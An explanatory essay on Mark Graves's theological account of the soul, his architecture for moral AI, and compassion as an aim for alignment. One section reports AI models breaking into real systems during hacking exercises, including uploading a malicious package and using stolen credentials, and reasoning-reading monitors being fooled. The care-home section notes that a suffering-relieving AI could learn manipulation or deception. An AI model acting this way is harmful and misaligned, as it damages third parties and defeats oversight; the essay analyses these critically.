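# Mark Graves on Moral AI, Compassion and Theology

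## Mark Graves's career and his account of the soul

Mark Graves is an American computer scientist and theologian who works on the morality of artificial intelligence. He is research director of AI and Faith, a network that brings religious traditions into discussion of AI ethics, and an adjunct professor at the University of San Francisco. His recent writing bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. In *Theological Foundations for Moral Artificial Intelligence*, Graves (2022) uses the term "moral AI" for the system he would like to see, one that can navigate the moral side of its world and predict the moral consequences of its actions. This proposal draws on his older work on what a human person is, which centers on the soul.

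### From genomics to theology

Graves earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan in 1993, after degrees from Miami and Georgia Tech, according to the University of San Francisco's *Mark Graves*. His dissertation covered knowledge representation (putting facts into a form a program can reason with), machine learning and natural-language processing, as he told AI and Faith in *#WhoWeAre Wednesday*. He then applied AI to genomics. Routledge, publisher of his *Mind, Brain and the Elusive Soul* (2008), describes him as one of the first computer scientists on the Human Genome Project, at Baylor College of Medicine and in industry. When interest in AI slumped, he worked with databases and studied theology, and in 2005 he finished a master's degree in Berkeley with a thesis on the human soul.

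For a long time, Graves kept AI and theology apart as "parallel journeys", he said on the ReligionWise podcast episode *Religion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. That changed with a research project on care and compassion in Pasadena, involving Fuller Theological Seminary and Caltech. Graves had been looking for a bridge between neuroscience and spirituality, and was bringing some AI techniques into the study, when he realised that he could also use them to understand theological texts. Connecting AI to theology, he said, "wasn't just science fiction" any more. Until ChatGPT, he had seen AI as useful to theology, but he then came to think that theologians needed to say something to the people developing AI.

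In a fellowship at Fuller, Graves took computational approaches to moral psychology, the scientific study of how people perceive, judge and act on moral matters. In another fellowship, at the University of Notre Dame, he did the same for moral theology. He told AI and Faith that the fellowships moved him from general questions about AI and personhood to asking what it would take to construct a moral AI. Between and alongside academic posts, he worked in the health industry, as a clinical data scientist at Roam Analytics and on language processing at Parexel AI Labs.

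Graves said on ReligionWise that this mix of training matters because people in the two fields mostly talk past each other. In the startups where he worked, a development cycle could last three days, and a developer who ran into an ethical problem might have half an hour to look for help. Ethicists could offer the major ethical theories, which are better suited to a four-year degree. At religion conferences, he had heard speakers say that AI would never do some particular thing, and an AI practitioner in the room reply that it was already doing it. Because Graves is trained in both fields, he makes claims specific enough for specialists in either one to check, though his training doesn't make his proposals right.

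### The soul as information

*Mind, Brain and the Elusive Soul* is a work of theological anthropology, which uses theology to explain what a person is. Graves asks whether science argues against the existence of the soul, and he answers by redefining the word "soul". He had laid out the core of the argument in an essay a year earlier.

Graves starts from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who followed Aristotle in calling the soul the *form* of the body, meaning the organisation that makes its matter a living human being rather than a collection of the same chemicals. On this view, the soul is not a second thing inside the body, as many people picture it. Graves reads form as information. In AI and Faith's *An Interview with Mark Graves on The Making of Moral AI*, he said the two roughly correspond if information is understood in a stronger sense than the modern one. For Aquinas, it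 meant the essence of what something is, while people now tend to think of it as something they know or send through a computer.

Graves accepts only part of Aquinas's account. In *Peircean Approaches to Emergent Systems in Cognitive Science and Religion*, Graves (2007) objects that a substantial form, in Aristotle's sense, "cannot evolve", which conflicts with the view that human beings evolved. So he replaces the fixed essence with a pattern of relationships, and defines the soul as "the constellation of constitutive relationships that enables real possibility". A constitutive relationship is one without which the thing would not be what it is. "Real possibility" is the openness that a person's settled habits leave for something new. A life can become rigid and self-serving, or it can lose all regularity and become chaotic. In this account, the soul keeps a regular life open to new possibilities.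 It opens a lifeless body to the processes of life, a body with a brain to learning, an isolated individual to culture, and a member of a religious culture to spiritual relationships.

Information enters Graves's account because some of these relationships depend on something absent, as a wheel depends on its empty hub to turn. Graves (2009) develops the more telling example of DNA in *The Emergence of Transcendental Norms in Human Systems*. Each position along the molecule's backbone can hold any one of four bases. Because the position is open, whichever base fills it carries information, and the cell's machinery acts on that information. Graves calls such an opening, which an inventory of matter alone would omit, a constitutive absence (the idea comes from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon). He finds the same thing in the gaps between neurons, where changing connections make learning possible.

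Aquinas also held that the human soul can exist after the body dies. It is not obvious how a soul could do so if it is a pattern of relationships among bodily, mental and cultural processes, and the 2007 essay does not address that part of the doctrine.

### Emergence and the levels

Graves uses emergence to explain how a pattern of relationships can extend from chemistry to prayer. Emergence is the appearance, in a complex system, of properties that its parts do not have individually. Surface tension, for example, is a property of water but not of a single water molecule. In *Emergent Models for Moral AI Spirituality*, Graves (2021) defines a system as a collection of interacting elements that form an integrated whole. He sorts the systems that make up a person into levels, each with its own sciences, an idea he takes from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who founded general systems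 theory, and from later writers.

| Level | What belongs to it | What opens it up |
|---|---|---|
| Subatomic | Particles, quantum fields, spacetime | (lowest level) |
| Physical | Atoms and molecules | Ordinary mechanical cause and effect |
| Biological | Cells, organisms, the brain as an organ | DNA that passes on information |
| Psychological | The behaviour and mental life of an individual | A brain whose connections change with experience |
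| Social or cultural | Laws, institutions, rituals, religions | Symbolic language |
| Transcendent, or moral-spiritual | Goodness, beauty and truth as norms that cross cultures | Dealings between cultures |

Graves counts five levels in the 2009 and 2021 papers and six in the interview with AI and Faith. The extra one is the subatomic level, which he describes as a realm of potentiality, covering nature before it consists of "things." He already had six levels in the 2007 essay and briefly mentions a possible "subphysical" level in the 2009 paper, so the difference does not reflect a change of mind. His later design for an AI uses only the other five.

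The claim that these levels are really separate, and not just the subjects of different academic disciplines, rests on a distinction between weak and strong emergence. In weak emergence, a whole constrains its parts and people need new concepts to explain what happens, but no new kind of cause appears. In strong emergence, the new level has regularities and causal power of its own. Graves uses Deacon's three orders of emergence to locate the boundary between the two. Surface tension belongs to the first order, in which interactions smooth out differences. A snowflake belongs to the second, in which history also matters. Its existing crystals limit how new ones can form, and if an arm melts slightly, the flake develops a new shape instead of returning to the old one. Living things belong to the third order, which adds memory, because genes store information that regulates the organism and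 selection can change what they store. Graves holds that only this third order produces a new level. He accepts the consequence that there may have been biological activity before DNA, but no biological level.

The criterion is clear and works best near the bottom of the table. Graves conceded in 2007 that scientists could not model the steps from biology to mind, mind to culture or culture to the transcendent as precisely as the step from physics to biology, so the upper half of the scheme is closer to a research programme than an established result.

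In this account, mind emerges from biological processes in a social setting, and spirituality emerges from social, mental and linguistic life. Both are natural. Graves doesn't conclude that God is a human invention, because he separates an idea from what it refers to. A tree, for instance, exists even though the idea of a tree has a cultural history. The same caution leads him to change how he uses the levels. Von Bertalanffy meant them as descriptions of reality, but by 2021 Graves treats them as models of what people experience. They become levels of interpretation, or different ways of understanding the same thing. When a nurse holds a patient's hand, for example, one can understand this as pressure and warmth, nerve signals, comfort, part of a job, or an act of mercy, and none of these interpretations makes the others false.

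### Peirce, Royce and Mead

Graves's AI proposals also draw on three American thinkers. Charles Sanders Peirce, a founder of the philosophy of pragmatism, analysed meaning into a sign, the thing it stands for, and the interpretation it produces. Graves understands that interpretation as a disposition, a readiness to respond in a certain way. He also takes experience to consist of an encounter plus an interpretation of it, a definition that can be tried on a machine without first deciding whether the machine is conscious. He uses this account of interpretation to explain a shortcoming of early AI, arguing that programs of the "symbolic" school manipulated symbols by rule, but the symbols had no interpretive dispositions of their own.

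Josiah Royce treated interpretation as a group activity. In his community of interpretation, one person interprets a second to a third, and over time the members reach a shared understanding that belongs to no single member. They also share memories and hopes, work towards a common ideal, and forgive members who betray it and repent. Graves's standard example is the early church, which spent centuries interpreting the life of Christ. Royce's ethical test for such a group is "loyalty to loyalty", which means committing only to causes that leave other people free to commit to theirs, so long as theirs pass the same test. Graves told AI and Faith that he would consider an AI to have spirituality when it could take part in a community like this, sharing goals and mutual interpretations with people and other AI systems. This standard is demanding, but it is about participation and doesn't mention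 inner feeling.

Graves takes from the social psychologist George Herbert Mead the view that the self is a social product. Society exists first, and a child becomes aware of other people before turning that awareness on itself. Graves therefore distinguishes the "self", which is what a person constructs socially together with how others refer to that person, from the "soul", which is the person's essence, the whole pattern from chemistry upwards. The distinction is useful for an engineer, who could try to build a program that models itself as one actor among others, roughly as Mead describes, without deciding whether it has anything Aquinas would recognise as a soul.

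### How the book fared

Routledge prints praise for the book from the newsletter *ESSSAT News*, which called the thesis valid and a welcome corrective to the proposal to rid theology of the soul. It also quotes the philosopher of religion Philip Clayton, who called the book an "intriguing synthesis". Clayton is hardly neutral, since Graves took the transcendent level from Clayton's work. Natalie Emmons's critical 2008 review of *Mind, Brain and the Elusive Soul* is more useful. Emmons was then a postgraduate in the cognitive science of religion, which studies how people think about gods, souls and rituals. She found the book technical and hard to follow, and complained that it relied on philosophers and theologians and passed over her field's well-studied findings.

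This is a fair complaint about labelling, but it doesn't affect the argument. Graves's subject is cognitive science *and* religion, by which he means bringing religious thought into the study of the mind. Experiments on how people picture souls would neither support nor undermine a redefinition of the soul as a pattern of relationships.

Emmons had two further objections, both to the argument itself. One was that "soul" is the wrong word for what Graves defines. Emmons seems to have confused the soul with a level of experience above culture. The definition quoted in the review, "a systems constellation of constitutive relationships regardless of emergent level", doesn't place the soul at any particular level. Readers may still dislike the word for other reasons, especially if they expect a soul to outlive its body.

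Emmons's other objection was that the transcendent level is only an extension of culture, since the concept of the soul comes from cultural norms. Emmons compared it to love, which varies between cultures and stays within them. This reason is weak, because a concept that comes from culture can still refer to something culture did not make, but the conclusion is harder to dismiss. Graves's 2009 paper, which is not a reply to Emmons, contains his best case for a separate level. He argues that people everywhere value preserving life within their own group, share some aesthetic preferences, and distinguish a shared view of reality from one person's conflicting view. He adds that people can ask how "democratic" a democracy's conduct abroad is, which makes sense only if the norm has become independent of the community that produced it.

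The universals do little to support his case. Graves ascribes them to all "neurologically intact" humans, and if everyone shares them because everyone has much the same brain, the explanation lies in biology, several levels down. The point about judging a culture by its own norms is better, but a critic could reply that such criticism is itself part of culture. In 2021 Graves grants that one could regard spirituality as only weakly emergent from culture, but he cites the historical effects of religions as a sign that it is more than that. Money and writing also had enormous effects, yet his scheme gives neither its own level. So Emmons's doubt stands on this point. It weakens the AI work less than the book, because someone who uses the levels as models can keep moral interpretation separate for convenience, whether or not it is a separate level in nature.

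## A design for an AI that can model morality

In his 2022 article, Graves sets out an architecture for moral AI that specifies what a system would have to represent about the world and itself before it could weigh the moral consequences of its actions. He thought a team could plausibly build it with about as much effort as other major AI projects take. He told AI and Faith that he wasn't trying to build it himself because the tools weren't quite ready.

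### Why engineers would need a theologian

Graves describes a deadlock in which AI researchers could build a system for moral reasoning but don't know what it would have to learn. Philosophers and theologians could assemble its learning material, but until somebody builds the system, they can't tell what form that material should take. He wants a plan that both sides can work on, and he takes it from theological anthropology. His version is close to secular, since it places the machine in a world with sin and grace but doesn't attribute either to the machine.

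Graves wants more than a psychologist's account of what a person is, because building a moral AI is a normative job. A description of how people behave wouldn't settle how something with a different body and upbringing ought to behave, and moral theologians have long experience of arguing from what a creature is to what is good for it. This argument for theology is only half convincing. Most of the design's working parts come from systems theory, psychology and pragmatist philosophy, and an engineer could use them without any theology. But two of the ideas that shape the design come from theologians.

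Donald Gelpi, a Jesuit, thought that a self takes shape through its own decisions. When a person evaluates a situation and decides, the decision leaves a habit or tendency that influences later decisions. The self is all of these dispositions together. Graves asks only that an AI learn from its decisions in a way that affects later ones, which he notes most machine-learning systems already do. This requirement is so weak that even a film recommender meets it. It still leaves a place where virtue could develop, since a virtue in Aristotle's tradition is also a habit.

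Ignacio Ellacuría, a Spanish-Salvadoran philosopher and theologian, held that people perceive the world from inside a society and its history, so their perceiving already carries ethical responsibility. In his view, nobody first senses a neutral object and then works out its moral implications. Graves concludes that morality isn't something engineers add to an AI, because sorting the world into objects already involves choices that matter morally, whether or not anyone thought about them.

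To decide how much of a self the machine needs, Graves draws on the personality psychologist Dan McAdams, who describes a self that develops in three layers. An actor has stable traits and responds to its surroundings accordingly. An agent also has beliefs, desires and goals. An author makes a story of its life that gives it unity and purpose. Graves designs only for the actor. His AI would respond reliably in social situations and recognise itself as one of the parties acting in them, but it would have no motives. He calls this self-reckoning, meaning that the AI perceives that it exists in its world but is not aware of itself as a knower. This lets him put off the argument about machine consciousness, but it causes a problem when the AI has to choose between two goods.

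### Five ways to take a loaf of bread

The design has two dimensions. Along one, the AI keeps five kinds of model of the outside world, which match the levels of interpretation in Graves's earlier work. His example is a loaf of bread.

Someone who uses the loaf as a paperweight interprets it physically. In Graves's design, physical models describe how things extend in space and time, in a real room or a simulated one. Researchers in robotics and computer vision have built many such models, but even these involve judgement, because real things have blurred edges and the AI has to decide where one object stops and the next begins. Graves takes this point from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith.

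Someone who eats the loaf interprets it biologically. Models at this level cover growth, nutrition, reproduction and how organisms respond to light, sound or touch. Reaching for the loaf when hungry is a psychological interpretation. At this level, the AI models how animals perceive and act, possibly including their capacity for pleasure and pain. A machine with only the biological model could infer that a body needs food, but not that the man across the table wants this loaf and is about to grab it.

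Sharing the loaf is a social interpretation. Graves calls this level of the design sociotechnical, because AI and other technology are now part of the relationships. Its models cover rules, expectations and the conventions of language. Giving the loaf to the hungry is a moral interpretation, and the models at this top level cover values, norms and the ethical theories themselves. Graves uses a care robot to show the difference between the two levels. A robot that weighs its duty to help a patient against its duty not to harm them might need only the models from the social level down. If it has to judge whether an ethic of duty or an ethic of care suits the situation, it needs the top level.

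Each level depends on the ones below it, so an AI can't represent feeding the hungry without some model of hunger. Higher levels also influence lower ones. Graves cites the psychologists Larry Walker and Jeremy Frimer, who studied moral exemplars, people whose conduct others find worth copying. They found that exemplars use their personal ambitions to serve communal ends, while other people treat the two as in conflict. Graves wants an AI's higher models to supply the purposes for its lower-level goals in the same way. He also thinks that once a creature has the moral level, it covers everything the creature does. A person who could share bread with the hungry but doesn't has made a moral decision, and the same would be true of an AI that could interpret the world morally.

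Graves expected to start from an AI with roughly the intelligence of an animal and then add language and culture. Developers instead built large language models, which acquired language first, along with a great deal of what people have written about ethics, and lagged in handling the physical world. The levels are still useful as a checklist of what a system can model, but developers are now unlikely to build one in that order.

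### The machine in its own picture

Along the second dimension, the AI models itself in five stages that correspond to the five levels. Graves briefly mentions a robot delivering food, and the right-hand column below extends his bread example to that case.

| Stage of self-reckoning | What the AI tracks about itself | A robot delivering the loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, temporal or virtual extent | Where it begins and ends, and how it moves | Keeps its arm clear of people and doors |
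| Self-maintaining process | Its hardware, energy and copies, and how fast it uses resources | Recharges without draining power that others need |
| Causal actor | What its actions do to the goals of other creatures and machines | Registers that it is blocking someone's way |
| Sociotechnical actor | Its role, and what other people expect of it | Treats the loaf as a delivery that somebody is relying on |
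| Moral actor | How its conduct compares with norms such as human flourishing | Registers that it is carrying food past a hungry person |

Graves gives this its own dimension because he wants the AI to be both subject and object, as Mead thought a human self was, so that it can compare the effects it predicted with the effects it had. He admits that, from a purely objective standpoint, the AI could simply appear in its own world model as one more object, but such a model doesn't undergo the consequences of what it represents.

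The stages therefore need more than copies of the outside models. People represent a cup's position both relative to other objects, such as a book on the same table, and relative to their own hand, and Graves thinks a robot might need something similar. His examples for the second stage are computer viruses and programs that take over data centres and affect the local power supply. An AI that modelled its own niche could notice how quickly it was using up resources and limit its growth. For the causal actor, his example is an animal under attack. Fleeing is usually the better way to limit injury, but an animal that can model itself and its attacker may find that fighting would leave it less hurt. At this stage, "better" means only less damage. Graves wants the later stages to extend its meaning, first socially and then ethically.

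He says least about that extension, which is the hard part. At the fourth stage, the AI would need "some commitment to society", which people get partly from wanting approval. He concedes in a footnote that without some constructive emotional component "various psychopathologies could occur". At the fifth stage, the AI would monitor its behaviour against the Good, universal happiness, or Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. But an actor has no motives, so it could correctly classify its own conduct as unjust and have no reason to change it.

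### When goods conflict

Suppose the robot is taking the loaf to a household that ordered it and passes someone who is starving. Keeping a promise and feeding the hungry now pull in different directions. Graves treats conflicts like this as an open problem in machine ethics, and his long-term answer is practical wisdom, the capacity to judge and do what is good in a particular situation. He breaks the work into four tasks:

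- The top-level models must contain enough general ethical knowledge, which at present lies scattered across hundreds or thousands of scholarly texts.
- The moral-actor stage must detect that two demands conflict, and identify the AI's own part in the conflict.
- The lower levels must let the AI translate general goods into near ones, so that relieving hunger becomes this loaf and this person.
- The acting stages must bring those near goods about and feed the results back, so that the AI can revise its choice of near goods.

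This is a good account of how to find a conflict, but not of how to settle one. Graves writes that a "commitment, motivation, or other agentic goal might resolve" it, but those belong to the agent, the layer of the self that he left out. In the interview with AI and Faith he offers a simpler fallback, in which the AI asks a human what they would do. That works for a delivery robot, but less well for the other job he gives moral AI in the same interview, monitoring other AI systems through millions of interactions a second. The hard cases it passed to people could arrive faster than anyone could read them.

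Graves also claims that an AI with explicit models of many ethical systems, drawn from religions and cultures around the world, could "avoid the relativism intrinsic to social-level models". A system that learns only the customs of the society that built it is likely to mistake them for morality, and a wide collection does make that mistake easier to spot. But a relativist holds that nothing outside the competing systems decides between them, and adding more systems doesn't provide a way to decide. If a strict believer in promises would have the robot deliver the loaf as agreed, and a utilitarian would have it feed the starving man, accurate models of both views don't settle what the robot should do. It could count votes, but the result would depend on which systems somebody had included and how many variants of each. Graves partly concedes this when he writes that any collection could contain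 bias and that, until practical wisdom develops, the AI would probably depend in a fragile way on the precise configuration of its moral models.

### Loyalty and machine spirituality

Graves came closest to a principle of selection before he proposed the design, in *Shared Moral and Spiritual Development Among Human Persons and Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2017). There he offered Royce's rule of "loyalty to loyalty", which protects other people's freedom to choose their causes, as a moral stance from which humans and machines could develop their ethical frameworks together. He meant it to give them a common starting place, and he later told AI and Faith that he didn't aim to build an advanced AI on any specific moral theory.

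By 2021, Graves was using the rule to separate the causes one may ethically adopt from the rest. It excludes some systems, such as any that demands everyone else's submission, but many rival systems pass, and the rule doesn't rank them. The promise-keeper and the utilitarian both pass, so the rule doesn't settle what the robot should do with the loaf.

The 2021 paper defines spirituality as the experience of striving to bring one's life together around whatever one takes to be of ultimate value. Groups can have something like it. The members of a school or a neighbourhood share interpretations, which influence them more as the group becomes more committed. A group of people and AI systems working on a common project could already have this proto-spirituality, and researchers could study it by asking which values the group pursues in practice. An AI with spirituality in its own right, as a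 member of a community of interpretation, is further off because AI still lacks most of what Graves's definition requires: the felt experience of striving, self-awareness, the intentional integration of an identity, and the social mechanisms for making commitments.

He also says, oddly, that AI has operated in a "spiritual" realm since it began. He means that the symbols in early AI programs were well suited to ideas, such as the concept of a tree, but not to actual trees with a history and a setting. The difficulty, he says, is to make AI more human and material. This is a rather good diagnosis of what went wrong with those programs, but it depends on calling anything abstract "spiritual".

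Shannon Vallor, who works on the ethics of technology, has warned that people who hand care over to robots may diminish their own morality. Graves accepts the danger and adds that it would be unethical to build a care robot and prevent it from caring. He thinks developers should leave room for machines to make moral commitments, even if no machine can do so for decades, because by then it would be too late to start. He admits that the point is moot if a caring robot is impossible. His rule also protects people, since it forbids building AI that has to reduce the freedom of the humans it deals with. Even so, he is asking developers to preserve a freedom that machines might not have, and they could reasonably restrict a dangerous system first.

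### Knowing and doing

The design depends on a link between modelling morality well and behaving well. Graves was confident about that link in his interview with AI and Faith. He said people can study morality as much as they like without becoming more moral, partly because the brain keeps what they know apart from how they behave. "For a computer," he said, "there's no disconnect." If engineers built in respect for human dignity in the right way, the computer would "just automatically do it".

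That is true when someone has written the rule into the program. Language models acquire their behaviour through training, and they can describe a norm and then break it. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The assessment also describes an earlier evaluation, very close to the human gap, in which Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing after previously describing it as unethical.

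The most serious of the four incidents bears more directly on Graves's design. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding history, and the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but mostly didn't when it had a task to finish. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

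Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked. It attacked much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so better information did improve its conduct in that case.

These models were instructed to hack and ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic now regrets stating so firmly in its first report what they believed. Still, this is enough evidence to reject the remark about computers having no disconnect, at least for the kind of AI most people now use. The 2022 article holds up better because it treats getting the moral models to affect behaviour as a separate task, the last of Graves's four. His emphasis on self-reckoning also fits the Mythos 5 case, in which the AI misjudged what sort of world it was acting in and what its actions did there.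 It went wrong while interpreting evidence, which is where Ellacuría's account would lead one to look. Graves wants the moral models to direct the AI's goals, but he doesn't explain how to stop a goal from distorting the models.

It isn't obvious that a second AI would help. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded them too. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. If Graves's moral AI is to supervise other systems, it should not rely on their explanations of their own behaviour.

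### Wales and Xu on machine agency

The theologian Jordan Wales would grant the machine less than Graves does. In *Metaphysics, Meaning, and Morality* (2022), which appeared in the same journal issue as Graves's design, Wales asks what anyone can say about a computer's operations if their only significance is what people attribute to them, and he looks to Augustine for a way forward. In *Empathy and Instrumentalization*, he expects people to own artificial assistants, carers and even lovers that imitate and evoke empathy but have no inner life. On this view, an AI that models itself as a moral actor is using meanings that come from people, and preventing a care robot from caring does not wrong it.

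Graves can answer the first point. He doesn't claim that his AI has an inner life, and he follows Peirce in holding that the meaning of a thing consists of its conceivable practical effects. A model of hunger that changes where the robot takes the bread is therefore meaningful enough for his purposes. He has less to say about the second point. His case for the care robot rests on the possibility that someone will one day build a machine that cares, and a machine that only seems to care would not be progress toward one.

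In *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Ximian Xu of the University of Edinburgh grants machines a partial moral agency, as an extension of human moral agency. Xu uses a distinction from Reformed theology between an archetype, the original pattern, and an ectype, a copy or reflection of it, and treats the machine's agency as the ectype. Xu draws on the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who with Keith Miller compared a person opening a door for someone with a heavy package to an electronic door that does the same. Both serve the same function, but only the person's act has social meaning in itself. Johnson grants that computers carry their designers' intentions, but denies that they ever intend to act, because intending to act requires freedom.

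Xu also criticises Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who argue that machines can be moral agents. Xu objects that modelling morality with the methods of computer science simplifies it, when moral life is complex and its rules may vary over time. The objection applies to Graves too, but he has a fair answer. He asks for many models, treats their norms as products of history, and wants the system to keep learning. Every model simplifies, and that is a problem here only if the model leaves out something that matters to the decision.

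Graves is weaker on responsibility. He says that people who choose to leave morality out of an AI have made a moral choice. He also mentions that society might give an AI the standing of a judge or a loan officer even though it has no agency of its own, but he doesn't work out who would answer for its mistakes. Xu and Johnson hold the humans who design and use the system responsible.

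## Compassion and practical wisdom as aims for AI alignment

The AI that Graves designed in 2022 could represent a starving man and its own part in passing him by, but it had no reason to stop for him. In his later work, Graves supplies that reason by proposing that developers build compassionate AI, which recognises suffering and acts to relieve it. He also wants them to give it enough practical wisdom to respond well in a particular case. He proposes compassion and practical wisdom as aims for AI alignment in general, though he develops the idea mostly for hospitals and care homes.

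### From data scientists to machines

Graves began with the people who build the systems. In *Cultivating Moral Attention* (2021), he and the philosopher Emanuele Ratti objected to treating ethics in health data science as compliance with agreed principles. They wanted data scientists to develop a virtue, the habit of noticing when a technical choice matters morally. A principle of fairness doesn't help a programmer who hasn't noticed, for example, that dropping every patient with an incomplete record may exclude patients who couldn't afford regular visits.

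A year later, Graves shifted his focus from the developer to the machine in *Apprehending AI moral purpose in practical wisdom*. In the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, he calls the near goods of his moral AI design "proximate goods", which practical wisdom aligns with an ultimate Good that a society interprets together. Graves wanted that interpretation to be pluralistic, which leaves the content of the Good open.

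Graves, Jane Compson, Ali-Reza Bhojani, Cyrus Olsen and Thomas Arnold proposed compassion as a core value for AI in a 2024 *Theology and Science* editorial, which AI and Faith's *Compassionate AI and the Alignment Problem* summarises. They found support for it in Christian thought in the tradition of Aquinas, which treats compassion as a virtuous act of charity, in Islam, which treats it as a divine quality, and in Buddhism, which makes it integral to its path. They argue that suffering gives an ethical framework a universal basis because everyone suffers. That basis is less helpful when the traditions disagree about what would relieve someone's suffering.

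Some AI companies have moved in a similar direction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude favours good values and judgment over strict rules. In a passage quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, it calls for genuine care "combined with the practical wisdom to apply this skillfully in real situations". In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised its public description of model behaviour around five values, including care. It also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. These similarities are not evidence that Graves influenced either company, and OpenAI's priorities differ from his because it makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

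### Suffering as a loss of self

An AI needs some account of what suffering is before it can aim to relieve it. Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, define suffering as the distress of losing, or being about to lose, "some aspect of one's self". They adapt the clinical understanding of pain, which refers to actual or threatened loss of tissue, and extend it from the body to a person's material, social and spiritual life. For example, a retired teacher who no longer recognises her old pupils may suffer badly without being in pain.

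The definition of suffering requires an experience of loss, so a man with dementia who has cheerfully forgotten his profession isn't suffering from that loss, even though he has lost a good deal of himself.

The definition also leaves open what relief consists of. Graves and Compson draw on the Buddhist view that people suffer partly because they take a changing stream of experience for a fixed self that they own. If so, the teacher might need help letting go of her old role more than a reunion with her pupils. The definition doesn't settle which she needs, so the AI needs judgment. Graves and Compson borrow the philosopher Peter Hershock's description of Buddhist wisdom as a "moral compass" rather than a "moral telescope", meaning that it corrects a person's course without giving a clear view of the destination.

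### A question at night in a care home

A 2025 article on artificial practical wisdom in the journal *AI and Ethics* divides moral deliberation into sensitivity, judgment, motivation and regulation. The psychologist James Rest had proposed a similar set in the 1980s. Graves and Compson use a different but fairly compatible list, five elements of compassion from a review by Clara Strauss and colleagues: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person, tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that result, and being moved to act.

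Suppose a woman with dementia, whose husband died six years ago, has an AI companion in her care home room. She wakes at three in the morning and asks it where he is.

Sensitivity means noticing that something is wrong and recognising what it is. Affective computing, which reads emotion from faces, voices and posture, could detect the fear in her voice. Graves and Compson think this element already has a solid technical foundation, but they warn that such software sometimes needs context to interpret what it detects. In the context of a marriage, she may be afraid that her husband has left her, and an answer about where he is wouldn't address that fear. Graves and Compson say that moving from detecting distress to recognising suffering would not obviously take more work than earlier advances in language processing or self-driving cars, but both of those took decades.

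Judgment means choosing a response. The companion could tell her that her husband is dead, but she might hear it as if for the first time. It could also say he is at work, ask what he was like, or call the night carer. In Graves's terms, calming her is the proximate good, and the companion has to pursue it in a way that fits the larger good of a life among people who respect her. It also has to consider other people's suffering, because the only carer on shift may be sitting with a dying man. An engineer could train a model on the decisions of experienced carers and give it a record of what this woman values. But carers disagree about such cases, so the training data would include their disagreements.

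Motivation means having a reason to act on that judgment. Human compassion includes feeling for the person in distress, and Graves and Compson describe two positions on whether a machine needs this. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that AI must be fully empathetic, perhaps with some stand-in for suffering of its own, or it may behave like a sociopath. The other position treats the motive as more basic than the feeling. On this view, a motive requires a way to detect a relevant signal and a suitable behaviour in response, so a machine could have a compassionate motive if it detected suffering and acted to relieve it, whether or not it felt anything.

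Engineers could attempt this simpler version now by rewarding a system when distress falls. Graves and Compson argue that compassion has the advantage of making the relief of suffering an explicit aim, whereas other AI pursues it through proxies. But the companion can't observe suffering directly, only agitation, which is another proxy. If its training rewards less agitation, it will learn whatever quiets her fastest, which could be the story about work or a recommendation to sedate her.

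Regulation means carrying the response through. For a human carer, this includes tolerating their own distress and impatience, which is harder when someone asks the same question for the fifteenth time. Graves and Compson report that health professionals often become less compassionate the longer they do the job. A machine without feelings has no distress or impatience to tolerate, which may be its clearest advantage here.

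The companion still has to be reliably gentle. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that language models have an internal emotional organisation that affects their behaviour but lack character in Aristotle's sense, in which habit has shaped emotion into stable dispositions that suit the circumstances. The paper contrasts disposition with "performance under constraint". A companion that is gentle only because its instructions constrain it may do well until the woman does something nobody anticipated.

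### When relief conflicts with truth or freedom

Few people would object if the companion asked the woman about her husband. Telling her that he is at work is a harder case, because it might well comfort her more. Graves and Compson give no rule for choosing between comfort and honesty. Graves told ReligionWise that an AI pretending to be human crosses a "red line", which would presumably rule out answering in the husband's voice. But a companion that is open about being a machine could still lie about where he is.

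Now suppose she gets up to look for him, and the companion controls the door. Graves and Compson treat respect for a patient's autonomy as a requirement, and they take seriously the ethicist Angeliki Kerasidou's worry that AI could bring in a new paternalism, exercised by algorithms instead of doctors. They want systems that adapt to each patient's values, including those of patients from cultures that understand the self as more interdependent. They also suggest that an AI able to recognise suffering could identify when an institution's procedures restrict a patient's freedom. For example, a care home might lock its doors at eight because it is short of staff.

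Their definition of suffering partly protects autonomy. If the companion locks the door and she feels the loss of autonomy, it has caused suffering while trying to prevent it. But this protection depends on her noticing. If the companion distracts her so skilfully that she never realises it kept her in, she experiences no loss, and the same is true of a lie she never discovers. So an AI that aimed only at relieving suffering, defined this way, would have a reason to become good at manipulation.

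Truth and freedom therefore have to count separately. *Phronetic Attention to Suffering and Health Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an abstract for the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion, partly addresses this by proposing that AI in healthcare model people's "health agency" alongside several dimensions of their suffering. It names eldercare as an urgent test case. Such a model would at least let the companion register that it had overridden her. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give that when it is three in the morning and cold outside.

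### Who aligns the judgment?

This dependence on judgment makes the approach circular, as the 2025 article acknowledges. Practical wisdom is supposed to align the AI, but it includes moral judgment, which developers would have to align first.

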